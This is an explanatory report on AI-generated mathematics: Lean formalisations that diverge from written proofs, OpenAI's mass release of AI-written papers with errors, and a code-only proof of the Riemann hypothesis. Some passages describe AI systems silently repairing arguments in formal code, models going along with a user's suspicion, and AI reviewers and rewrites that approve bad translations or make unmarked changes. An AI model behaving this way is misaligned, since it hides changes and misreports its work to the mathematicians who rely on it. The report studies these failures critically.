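It also limits how large φ and its derivatives can be. The method is to write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂) except (0, 0), and divide each wave by a fixed multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂ to get the corresponding wave of φ. This divisor is never zero, because √2 is irrational, but it can be close to zero. For example, when k = (12, −5), (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂ is about −0.03. Dividing by such a small number makes a wave larger, and if this happened too often, the sum for φ might not converge.

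The paper counts powers of |k|, the length of k:

1. Dividing by the small number costs at most one power of |k|.
2. Taking m derivatives of φ costs another m powers.
3. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k| to the power m + 4.
4. The terms of the sum therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³.

The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from the origin is roughly proportional to r, so the total is at most a constant times the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over r = 1, 2, 3, …, which is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, the terms would be 1/r and the sum would be infinite, so this argument requires at least four extra derivatives.

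The closest Lean theorem that Bastounis and colleagues found requires five derivatives beyond order m. Its assumptions involve derivatives of order `w.length + 5`, where `w.length` corresponds to m.

| | Paper, Lemma 8.6 | Lean theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of F needed to bound m derivatives of φ | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| How fast the terms of the sum shrink | Third power of the frequency | Fourth power of the frequency |

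The Lean theorem is weaker than the printed lemma because it assumes a fifth derivative, so it does not establish the bound as printed. The calculation above shows that the printed bound is nevertheless correct, given the paper's earlier estimate for the small divisors. The difference also looks harmless, because the paper applies the lemma to functions with bounds on derivatives of every order, and the formal proof reached the theorem with five. The mismatch is therefore not evidence of an error in the paper.

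### A different route to a pressure bound

The second, larger mismatch is in a step of the uniqueness argument. To rule out a smooth solution with bounded energy for all time, the paper shows that two solutions with the same force and starting conditions must have the same velocity. One step bounds the effect of the difference between their pressures when the comparison is restricted to a large region. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities in that region, while the Lean version also depends on how sharply that difference varies from point to point.

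The paper and the Lean code prove the bound differently. The paper cites a published theorem about *Riesz transforms*, operations it uses to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof instead combines an easier fact about Riesz transforms with another standard inequality, so the Lean check could not have caught a mistake in how the paper quoted the theorem. The Lean bound is stronger in that it holds at every moment, while the paper allows exceptions at a set of times with total length zero.

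Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages, and each time it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes. They had told it that they suspected a mistranslation, and models often go along with what a user suggests, so the answers needed checking. Comparing them with the code manually was "delicate and highly time consuming", which is why the team describes only two cases in detail, although they expect there are more.

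### Claims about the paper and claims about the theorem

Press coverage made the finding sound worse than it was. The full headline of Reed's *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift* (2026) calls the shift an error in the proof. But in the article, Hansen says his team does not call the written proof wrong, and adds, "Nor do we say that it is correct." Reed also writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical. But the description of the code mentions only the "results", which could mean just statements C and D. If the word includes every numbered lemma, the description claims too much.

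Fabian Circelli's complaint, quoted in the same article, is broader: "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review." Lean can replace a referee's judgement that a theorem is true, but not the referee's reading of the paper. The risk is greatest for people who rely on AI to write code they cannot read, because they would have trouble noticing that the AI had repaired their argument in the code. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) had already described mathematicians converting their written proofs this way, especially those who did not know Lean well.

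In a discussion of how far to trust the Lean proof by itself, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity suggested that a wrongly coded statement was a more likely problem than a bug in Lean. Checking the statement is sensible, but it doesn't verify the paper's lemmas. The blog's post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in an explainable way. A paper written later, perhaps in a hurry, may have been checked far less than the code.

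### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about why faithful translation is difficult. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem.

A textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which a given equation has no solution in natural numbers, then set r = 1/(n + 1) and note that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is 2x + 3y = n, the smallest number with no solution is n = 1, so r = 1/2. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so no such n exists and r is undefined.

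A faithful translator should translate the first version and refuse the second. Lean's usual command for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, `sInf`, gives 0 when the set is empty. A translation of the second version that uses `sInf` would therefore set n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept the remark about r.

The theorem covers equations that set a polynomial equal to zero. With nine or more unknowns besides n, no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether there is an n for which it has no solution, even if the algorithm can use a perfect solver of the halting problem. For any one n, the solver would settle whether the equation has a solution, because a program that tries every possibility stops exactly when it finds a solution. But even if the equation has a solution for every n checked so far, it might not for a later n, so checking each n in turn may never give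 an answer, and the theorem rules out every other method too.

More complicated definitions of the same kind can be arbitrarily hard, as measured by a standard ranking of problems that no program can solve. This is the precise meaning of the claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

### What the hardness theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns a translator that must answer correctly for every equation on an infinite list, either by giving a faithful translation or by saying that none exists. It doesn't rule out a translator that may also answer "I cannot tell". Similarly, programmers can prove that a particular program halts even though the halting problem is undecidable in general.

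A particular paper is usually much easier than the worst case. An author who defines "the smallest n such that" something holds normally proves that one exists, and a referee would object if the proof were missing. Lean can enforce the same standard, because `Nat.find` requires a proof that a suitable number exists before it returns the smallest one. Requiring `Nat.find` instead of `sInf` in such definitions would make this silent mistranslation fail visibly.

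Ordinary ambiguities are also milder. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six formal objects that an integral sign might stand for, but a reader can usually tell from the context which one is meant. The mismatch in Lemma 8.6 has a simpler explanation, which is that any valid Lean proof would do, so the system did not have to reproduce the number. The hardness theorem does not explain this mismatch, because "m + 4" is unambiguous.

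Attempts to translate whole books and theories into Lean have had mixed results. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks, with AI systems doing most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Lean users quickly found serious faults. Jack McCarthy, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

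By November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, independent experts were satisfied with Axiom Math's much larger formalisations, which include a huge algebraic geometry textbook. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. So formalisation can test a written argument, as long as somebody records where the argument had to change.

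*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) builds part of this comparison into the process. A language model must approve each formal statement against the source passage before the system tries to prove it, and the system locks approved statements. A check like this might have caught the extra derivative in Lemma 8.6. It would not stop the system from proving a faithful statement by a different argument from the written one, and Meta's experience shows that AI reviewers can approve bad translations.

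### What a reader may infer

If Lean code passes the tests for AI-written proofs, its formal statement is proved, and a reader who has matched that statement to the intended theorem can cite the theorem without further checks. For Navier–Stokes, the code's description lists statements C and D. The paper's main theorem also states that the fluid starts at rest and that the force acts only in a bounded region for a limited time. Anyone who relies on those details should confirm that the formal statement includes them.

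The written paper's conclusion is true, but the paper still needs its own check because a proof can reach a true conclusion even if one of its lemmas is false, as in the proof about the cubic. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can read its short proof, or use the Lean version and allow for a fifth derivative. To trust the whole argument, readers need either referees to check it, or a list that pairs each numbered statement with a Lean theorem and a comparison of the proofs.

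The distinction matters most when mathematicians already doubt a written proof. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that, as of 10 November 2026, Helfgott's proof has been formally verified. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is proved, but the verification supports the written argument only as far as the code follows it.

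## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: results that experts struggled to read

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published another 722 AI-written papers. They claim to solve, or make substantial progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Many came with Lean proofs, but specialists often could not follow the papers' arguments, even in subjects they had worked on for years.

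The Navier–Stokes result had taken about 10,000 AI agents working together. OpenAI said that almost every new result came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, priced very roughly at $100 to $1,000. It reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

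OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It therefore published something on about 9% of them and claims to have fully solved about 6%. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems. OpenAI also released the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

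### How many papers have Lean proofs?

Published figures for Lean coverage differ partly because they measure different things. OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results from 719 papers, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). OpenAI had by then withdrawn three of the original 722. Kevin Buzzard's figure of 45%, on the Xena blog, includes every paper with Lean code, even if the code proves only an intermediate result. That is about 325 papers, so about 25 would have Lean code but no formalised main result.

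Buzzard's more detailed count suggests lower coverage. He counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but the code for about 38 of them does not state the main result, which leaves about 252, or 35% of 722. The two counts are hard to reconcile fully, because Buzzard may be counting theorems rather than papers and OpenAI's own records are inconsistent. For example, *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), which surveyed 38 of the 372 problems, found that the release's Lean catalogue omits a result that the documentation lists as fully formalised. Probably between 35% and 42% of the papers have a Lean proof of their main theorem, and the rest depend on their written arguments.

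For example, the Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture stops at Corollary 5.4. The conjecture concerns *multiplicity*, a number that measures how irregular a point on a shape is. An ordinary point on a curve has multiplicity 1, and a point where the curve crosses itself once has multiplicity 2. Lech conjectured that this number cannot fall when one enlarges the algebraic system describing the point in a certain well-behaved way. Readers can rely on Lean for the corollary but have to trust the paper for the conjecture itself. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI went ahead with the release while some formalisations were incomplete.

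### Errors found so far

On 7 October, a day after publishing the three papers, OpenAI withdrew them because of a sign error. None of them had Lean code. By 10 October the repository's history file also recorded repairs to 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at the frontier of mathematics.

Seventeen papers out of 722 is only 2.4%, but after four days hardly anyone had read the papers closely. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker, OSVerify, later found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI papers. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The papers' main conclusions held after revision.

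The eleven papers may not all come from the October release. One concerns four-dimensional Kakeya sets, a subject of the October papers, but another concerns the unit distance result, which OpenAI first announced in May. All eleven claim progress on central problems, so they are not a random sample. Even so, eleven out of eleven suggests that the written proofs contain many more mistakes than the history file recorded, though most may be repairable.

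A clean review from an AI system can be weak evidence that a proof is correct. OSVerify found a major error in an algebra proof from another paper, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

Some papers also rely on others in the release, so an error in one can undermine several. A 62-page paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. It has no Lean proof and depends on two other new papers, so anyone checking the result has to check all three.

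### A seven-page proof and a two-page one

Even a correct proof can be too hard to read, as the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer found a few months before the release. *Even more on AI and math* (2026) describes a problem that Conitzer posed in 2015 and never managed to solve. In June, his colleague Ryan O'Donnell sent him a solution by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. O'Donnell had suggested trying to prove that the problem was *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for many other problems that seem to have none. ChatGPT found a proof on its first attempt, in just under an hour.

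The proof was more than seven pages long and superficially well written, but it gave little intuition and introduced so much notation that Conitzer could not keep it all in his head. He and O'Donnell had AI systems look for faults and test many examples, and the systems found no faults. Conitzer thought the proof was probably correct but decided it would be easier to prove the theorem himself.

Conitzer's own proof takes two pages and proves something slightly stronger. Knowing which answer to aim for helped him, and he admits that people find their own proofs easier to remember than other people's. Still, his proof shows that the problem did not require such a complicated argument. Conitzer thought ChatGPT had kept going at a stage where most mathematicians would have looked for a simpler approach because the argument was getting too complicated.

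### Complaints about the October papers

The most detailed complaints concern Subhash Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture*. It is about equations such as x − y = 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number p, as the hours do on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. For x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and x − z = 2, setting z = 0 gives y = 1 and then x = 2. If the last equation were x − z = 3, at most two of the three could hold. The conjecture says that even when some values satisfy 99% of the equations in a large system, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy just 1% of them, provided p is large enough.

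Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes the text messages she sent him on the night of the release. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She found much of it unclear and the citations often irrelevant. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results. She described its central construction, a new code, as "some alien craziness".

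Moshkovitz also had trouble finding out what the paper claimed about that code. Such a construction needs two guarantees. *Completeness* means that a good solution passes its test, and *soundness* means that anything that passes often enough must come from a good solution. A human author would normally state both together, but Moshkovitz had to ask GPT-6 Astra, which assembled them from claims all over the paper.

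Other mathematicians had similar trouble. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Wilton, after a quick look, thought the papers "vary wildly in quality". Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, wrote that most, and perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read.

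Length is part of the problem, as some of the papers are 170 to 200 pages long. Xie also mentions nested limits and large numbers of parameters, which can force a reader to trace dependencies through many sections to find the main idea.

Unfamiliar vocabulary also makes the manuscripts harder to read. Xie's survey describes "triangular polynomial cells" with "descending precision budgets", a "coupled purity bootstrap" and a "latent alphabet gadget". Claude Fable 5.1 did the first reading for the survey, so some of these names may come from Claude rather than the papers. Xie gives each term a specific mathematical role, though they sound as odd as chronoarithmics. For example, the coupled purity bootstrap is a criterion for showing that a physical system has a gap between its lowest energy and the next.

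Lean code can be even less readable, because names make no difference to the kernel. Someone could rename AlwaysPrime, the false claim about n² + n + 41, to `q7` throughout the file, and Lean would still accept the refutation. Xie describes the names in OpenAI's Lean proof of a major result on computer memory and randomness as "obfuscated". Obscure names are a nuisance inside a proof, but they are more serious in the definitions, because a person has to read those to check the formal statement.

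Padding also makes the Lean proofs longer. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) compared 36,336 theorems from OpenAI's Lean code with Mathlib and found that about 40% of OpenAI's proofs contained redundant intermediate claims. It also used a statistical model trained on Mathlib to measure how predictable the proofs were. Overall, OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's both scored 3.27 bits per step, where a higher figure means less predictable steps. But the redundant claims were easy to predict and lowered OpenAI's average. Among proofs without them, OpenAI's scored 3.37 and Mathlib's 3.13. OpenAI's code therefore contains both more padding and more unusual reasoning than its average suggests, much like the First Proof answers that dwelt on easy steps.

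Some of the strangeness may come from habits that AI systems share. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had AI systems prove propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier propositions each proof cited. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and the difference held across models. AI and human proofs diverged more often on propositions with more complex proofs. A reader trained on human proofs may therefore find a correct AI proof hard to follow simply because its approach is unfamiliar.

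### Which complaints suggest an error?

Moshkovitz's most serious complaint is that the paper used earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. Many false proofs have this kind of gap, so the complaint is much stronger evidence of an error than bad writing alone. However, the conjecture also has a Lean proof, and Xie judged its formal statement to be the full conjecture, though without compiling the code. If the code passes the tests for AI-written proofs, the theorem is true, even if the paper's own argument fails.

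Unclear details matter more in papers with no Lean proof. One such paper claims to have found a new way of wrapping a very high-dimensional sphere around a lower-dimensional one. Its proof includes about 1,700 lines of calculation. According to Xie, several intermediate results are determined only up to a nonzero factor, which could be negative, but a later test depends on their signs. The paper may settle the signs elsewhere, but a sceptical reader should check this first. The paper has a section on reproducing its computations but supplies no code.

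The proofs in another group of papers involve choosing a long series of enormous numbers, and Xie recommends checking the order of the choices. Suppose one step requires a whole number A larger than B, and another requires a positive whole number B larger than A². Each requirement makes sense alone, but no two numbers satisfy both. In a 200-page paper, the two steps could be a hundred pages apart.

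Missing citations deny credit to earlier work but are little evidence of whether a result is correct. A paper on the motion of charged particles uses a method related to earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim but never mentions them. The summary of the model's reasoning cites them six times, so the model evidently had information about their work but left it out of the paper.

The table sorts the main complaints by what they suggest.

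| Complaint | What it suggests | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The paper uses an earlier theorem without showing that it applies | Possible error | Check each condition of the theorem |
| A sign or the order of choices is unclear | Possible error | Work through that step in full |
| The proof relies on another unchecked paper | Possible error in the other paper | Check the other paper first |
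| A term has no definition | Possible error, or a careless omission | Find a definition that makes every use of the term correct |
| Claims about one object are scattered through the paper | Bad writing | Collect them into one statement |
| There is too much notation and no motivation | Bad writing | Work out the smallest interesting case |
| Citations are irrelevant | Bad writing, unless a step depends on one | Remove them and see whether the proof still works |
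| Earlier work is missing | Lack of credit | Search for the main ideas separately |

General disbelief is not on the list because it doesn't identify a step to check, and a surprising theorem can provoke it whether the theorem is true or false. For example, when Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the release, it dismissed at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination".

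### Rewriting the proofs

If the trouble is only bad writing, someone can rewrite the proof. Lance Fortnow, who shares a blog with Gasarch, asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch asked why OpenAI hadn't done the same. The question is fair, since a rewrite would probably have taken very little effort compared with the time experts spent on the original.

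But an AI rewrite needs its own check, even when the theorem has a Lean proof, because the model may make unmarked changes, such as dropping a condition or filling a gap. A rewrite is most useful as a guide to the original or as a draft for a specialist to correct.

Human experts took longer but also explained the idea. Moshkovitz spent most of October studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, with help from GPT-6 Astra. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, she probably understood it as well as anyone by the end of the month. She gave two talks on it in Berkeley and announced a third, on her "mental map" of the proof, for 4 November in Austin.

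Her map describes the main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard way to add redundancy to a message. It turns the two bits a and b into the four bits 0, a, b and a + b, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The message 10 becomes 0101, and 01 becomes 0011. These two codes differ in exactly half their places, as do the codes for any two different messages. A theoretical computer scientist who hears Moshkovitz's name for the construction knows where to begin, but would learn much less from "latent alphabet gadget", which is apparently Xie's name for it.

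Rewriting can also improve the theorem. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026), a machine learning paper, reports that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol supplied one step, along with "a somewhat opaque proof using a mysterious potential function". The step worked for only one way of measuring error. The human authors connected the step to a better-understood subject, which made the proof much shorter and let them split it into separate parts. They also added a step to cover other ways of measuring error and replaced some of the model's three-dimensional examples with two-dimensional ones.

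A famous result may get several rewrites. The Komlós conjecture says that for any list of vectors of length at most 1, one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed limit, however long the list. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what happened after the first proof. Akbas and Sra found a more general version that used heavy machinery. Much of that machinery was needed only to get the best limit, and Bandeira wrote up a simpler version without that part. Karingula and Lovett then found a proof that needed even less machinery. Guo, Fang and Lu used an AI system to find a fast way to choose the signs, and Bansal wrote a simplified account of how it differed from earlier attempts.

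Mathematicians are unlikely to give all 372 problems this much attention. Conitzer doubts that there are enough mathematicians to understand every AI proof deeply or find a more readable version. OpenAI has announced $5 million for a Simons Foundation initiative to help mathematicians examine and build on AI results, and the money may pay for some of this work. Experts have begun with the most famous theorems, so mistakes in the others may go unnoticed for longer.

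### The ideas inside the papers

Many mathematicians were impressed despite the writing. Roman Sauer called the solutions to problems 207 and 335 "deeply creative". He found in them one of his favourite techniques, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer had used it with Sabine Braun in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. OpenAI's model applied it to two problems that, according to Sauer, "could not be farther apart".

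The most celebrated paper, at 199 pages, was also one of the longest. It proves the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are spaced, all have real part 1/2. The paper proves that none of them has real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. Tim Santens had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called it a result "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full Riemann hypothesis.

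That paper was also easier to trust than most. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a reader can check the statement quickly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October human experts had worked through this proof, but not other recent AI proofs. The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis has since superseded the theorem, but mathematicians may still find uses for the earlier proof's methods.

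The originality of the ideas is less clear. Xie found several constructions with no known precedent, but also found that many papers apply established methods, such as Sauer's technique, in new settings. The survey identified no new general theory or conjecture. Its novelty judgements are provisional because Claude made the first assessments and some literature searches were incomplete.

Using an idea to prove another result is better evidence of its value than praise for its creativity. One of OpenAI's papers proves a limit on what circuits with three layers of logic gates can compute efficiently. Xie reports using a lemma from that paper to prove a limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers, and plans to publish the proof separately.

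## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof released only as computer code

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The only text that came with it was a four-page note, whereas OpenAI had produced papers, even if experts struggled to read them. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

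### The note and the code

Alpöge is a number theorist and a junior fellow of Harvard's Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's note dates the work from 6 October to 16 November and credits Claude with the decisive idea. Alpöge writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The code fills 175,187 files and contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to explain their purpose to a human reader.

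The note also said that a prose version drafted with Claude was over 250,000 pages long, and that Alpöge had chosen not to publish it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, said the length surprised him more than the claim did. Three days later Alpöge wrote on X that the page count was a joke, as Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports. He apologised and passed on Terence Tao's advice not to make jokes in scientific papers. He also admitted that the code was full of junk, though it compiles. The correction affects only the prose draft, since volunteers counted the Lean files and lines themselves.

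Alpöge and his collaborators released two other major results on the same day, both about fluids and made with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the three by how "digested" they were. The Euler result came first because it had a human-readable paper. The Navier–Stokes paper needed more work but had a clear strategy, and the Riemann hypothesis proof came last. All three had Lean proofs, so using AI and Lean does not by itself rule out a readable paper.

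### Why nobody had to read the proof

Lean's kernel checks the steps of a proof, so people need to check only the statement. Mathlib already contained a short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Sutherland's verification page reproduces. An equivalent way to write it is:

```
def ZetaZerosOnLine : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
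```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes the negative even numbers because mathematicians have long known that the function is zero there. It excludes 1 because the function has no value there in ordinary mathematics.

A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathlib includes proofs that `riemannZeta` equals this sum for those s and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a classical theorem, only one function has both properties. A reader can therefore trust the definition without studying how Mathlib constructs the function. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check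 in this way.

In the joint statement of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities express "full confidence" in the proof and report that it passes all four of Kevin Buzzard's tests for AI-written Lean code. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis exactly as that file states it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and each obtained the same exported proof.

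*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of checks, which Andrew Sutherland ran at MIT with Anthropic's Claude Code. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes. The independent kernel nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche, the kernel with a proof of its own consistency, took a little over three minutes. Anyone can repeat the faster check on a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

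The versions of the checkers con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof in Sutherland's tests. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers of the exported proof, but Maier reports that this check was still running the next morning. By then the kernel had accepted all 175,187 files in a separate run, and no checker had rejected anything.

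Alpöge's announcement also covers the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, here meaning the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in the digit 7. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for much wider families of functions, and the code does not settle those cases.

### What readers have found in the code

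By the end of the first day, a group of readers had mapped the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components, which form three stages:

1. The first stage concerns weighted sums over the primes up to x. After subtracting the expected size of each sum, it shows that a combination of the remainders stays below roughly √x throughout very long stretches of numbers.
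2. The second stage rules out zeros with real part above 1/2. A zero with real part 0.7, for example, would add a wave to the remainder whose height grows like x^0.7. When x is a trillion, x^0.7 is about 250 times √x. Sooner or later the wave would break through the limit from the first stage.
3. The third stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Apart from the negative even numbers, if s is a zero then so is 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.3 would therefore need a partner with real part 0.7, which the second stage has ruled out. Only 1/2 is left.

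The last two stages use well-understood methods, so the first is the difficult one. The readers tested this division by making the bound from the first stage an explicit assumption and having Lean check that the Riemann hypothesis follows from it. A reader can break up any enormous formal proof the same way, by replacing one part with an assumption of its conclusion and studying the rest separately.

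Alpöge traces the first stage to *Stepanov's method*, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial with a root repeated many times at each point. In the simplest setting, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold root at every point, there can be at most ten points. The whole numbers had no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. According to the note, Claude's idea was to imitate one with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes.

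Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo goes further into the details in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a working guide written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. Thirteen statements are a far better starting point than 819,000, but the guide does not fully prove any of them, so after two days people could read the outline of the proof but not its hardest part.

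### DeMillo and Lipton's case against unread proofs

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem gains acceptance through a social process in which other people read, criticise, generalise and use its proof. They were attacking attempts to prove computer programs correct by machine. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton renew the argument against OpenAI's October papers, which they call industrial pollution. Their preprint is dated 18 November, two days before Alpöge released his proof. The proof is a good test of their claims because they could not have fitted the claims to it.

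DeMillo and Lipton first object that somebody has to check the definitions. Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. It holds for a cube, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took another century to find a definition that excluded such shapes. DeMillo and Lipton expect the formal statement of any serious open problem to be a huge and fragile piece of software, and predict that for truly interesting theorems "formal provers will always report FAILED". The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample, because its statement is only a few lines long, experts had vetted it, and the checkers accepted the proof. The objection is more reasonable for theorems with long, new definitions.

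DeMillo and Lipton next question whether the proof checker can be trusted. A Lean proof depends on the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath, and any of them could have a fault. They rightly cite July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which two kernels accepted, as a warning. But the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how it was found, so they are wrong to say that a reader also has to trust the language model's reasoning. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass several kernels written in different programming languages, including two with proofs of their own consistency. Claude wrote con-leche, so an Anthropic model helped with both the proof and one of its checkers, but nanoda and Lean's official kernel do not depend on con-leche.

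The confirmation was itself a social process in which dozens of people shared computers, compared results and published their logs. But they did not need to read the argument, so the community accepted the theorem before doing the reading that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought was required.

The Lean community certified the code-only proof, which nobody could read, but not a human-written proof of the same hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the human-written proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo written without AI, on 20 November. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Vakil had released the draft a year earlier than planned, so it may not fairly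 represent finished human proofs.

### Building on a proof that nobody understands

Finally, DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof is useful because other people can apply its techniques elsewhere. If a graduate student cannot get a new way of thinking from a manuscript, they say, its utility is "effectively zero". This last objection would apply even if the definitions and the software were perfect.

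A proof that nobody understands can still be useful, because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton answer that interesting results of this kind stay valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. The statement "if the hypothesis holds, then X" does stay valid, but it does not establish X. For example, Deshouillers, Effinger, te Riele and Zinoviev showed in 1997 that if the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Alpöge's theorem removes the "if", which gives a second proof of Harald Helfgott's theorem without requiring anyone to understand the 17 million lines.

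Volunteers have already used the Lean code in this way, combining it with an existing formalisation to prove *Robin's inequality*. The combined proof passed a full check with Comparator. The inequality says that for every whole number n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log(log n), where log is the natural logarithm. It fails at 5040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality holds for every n above 5040 if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

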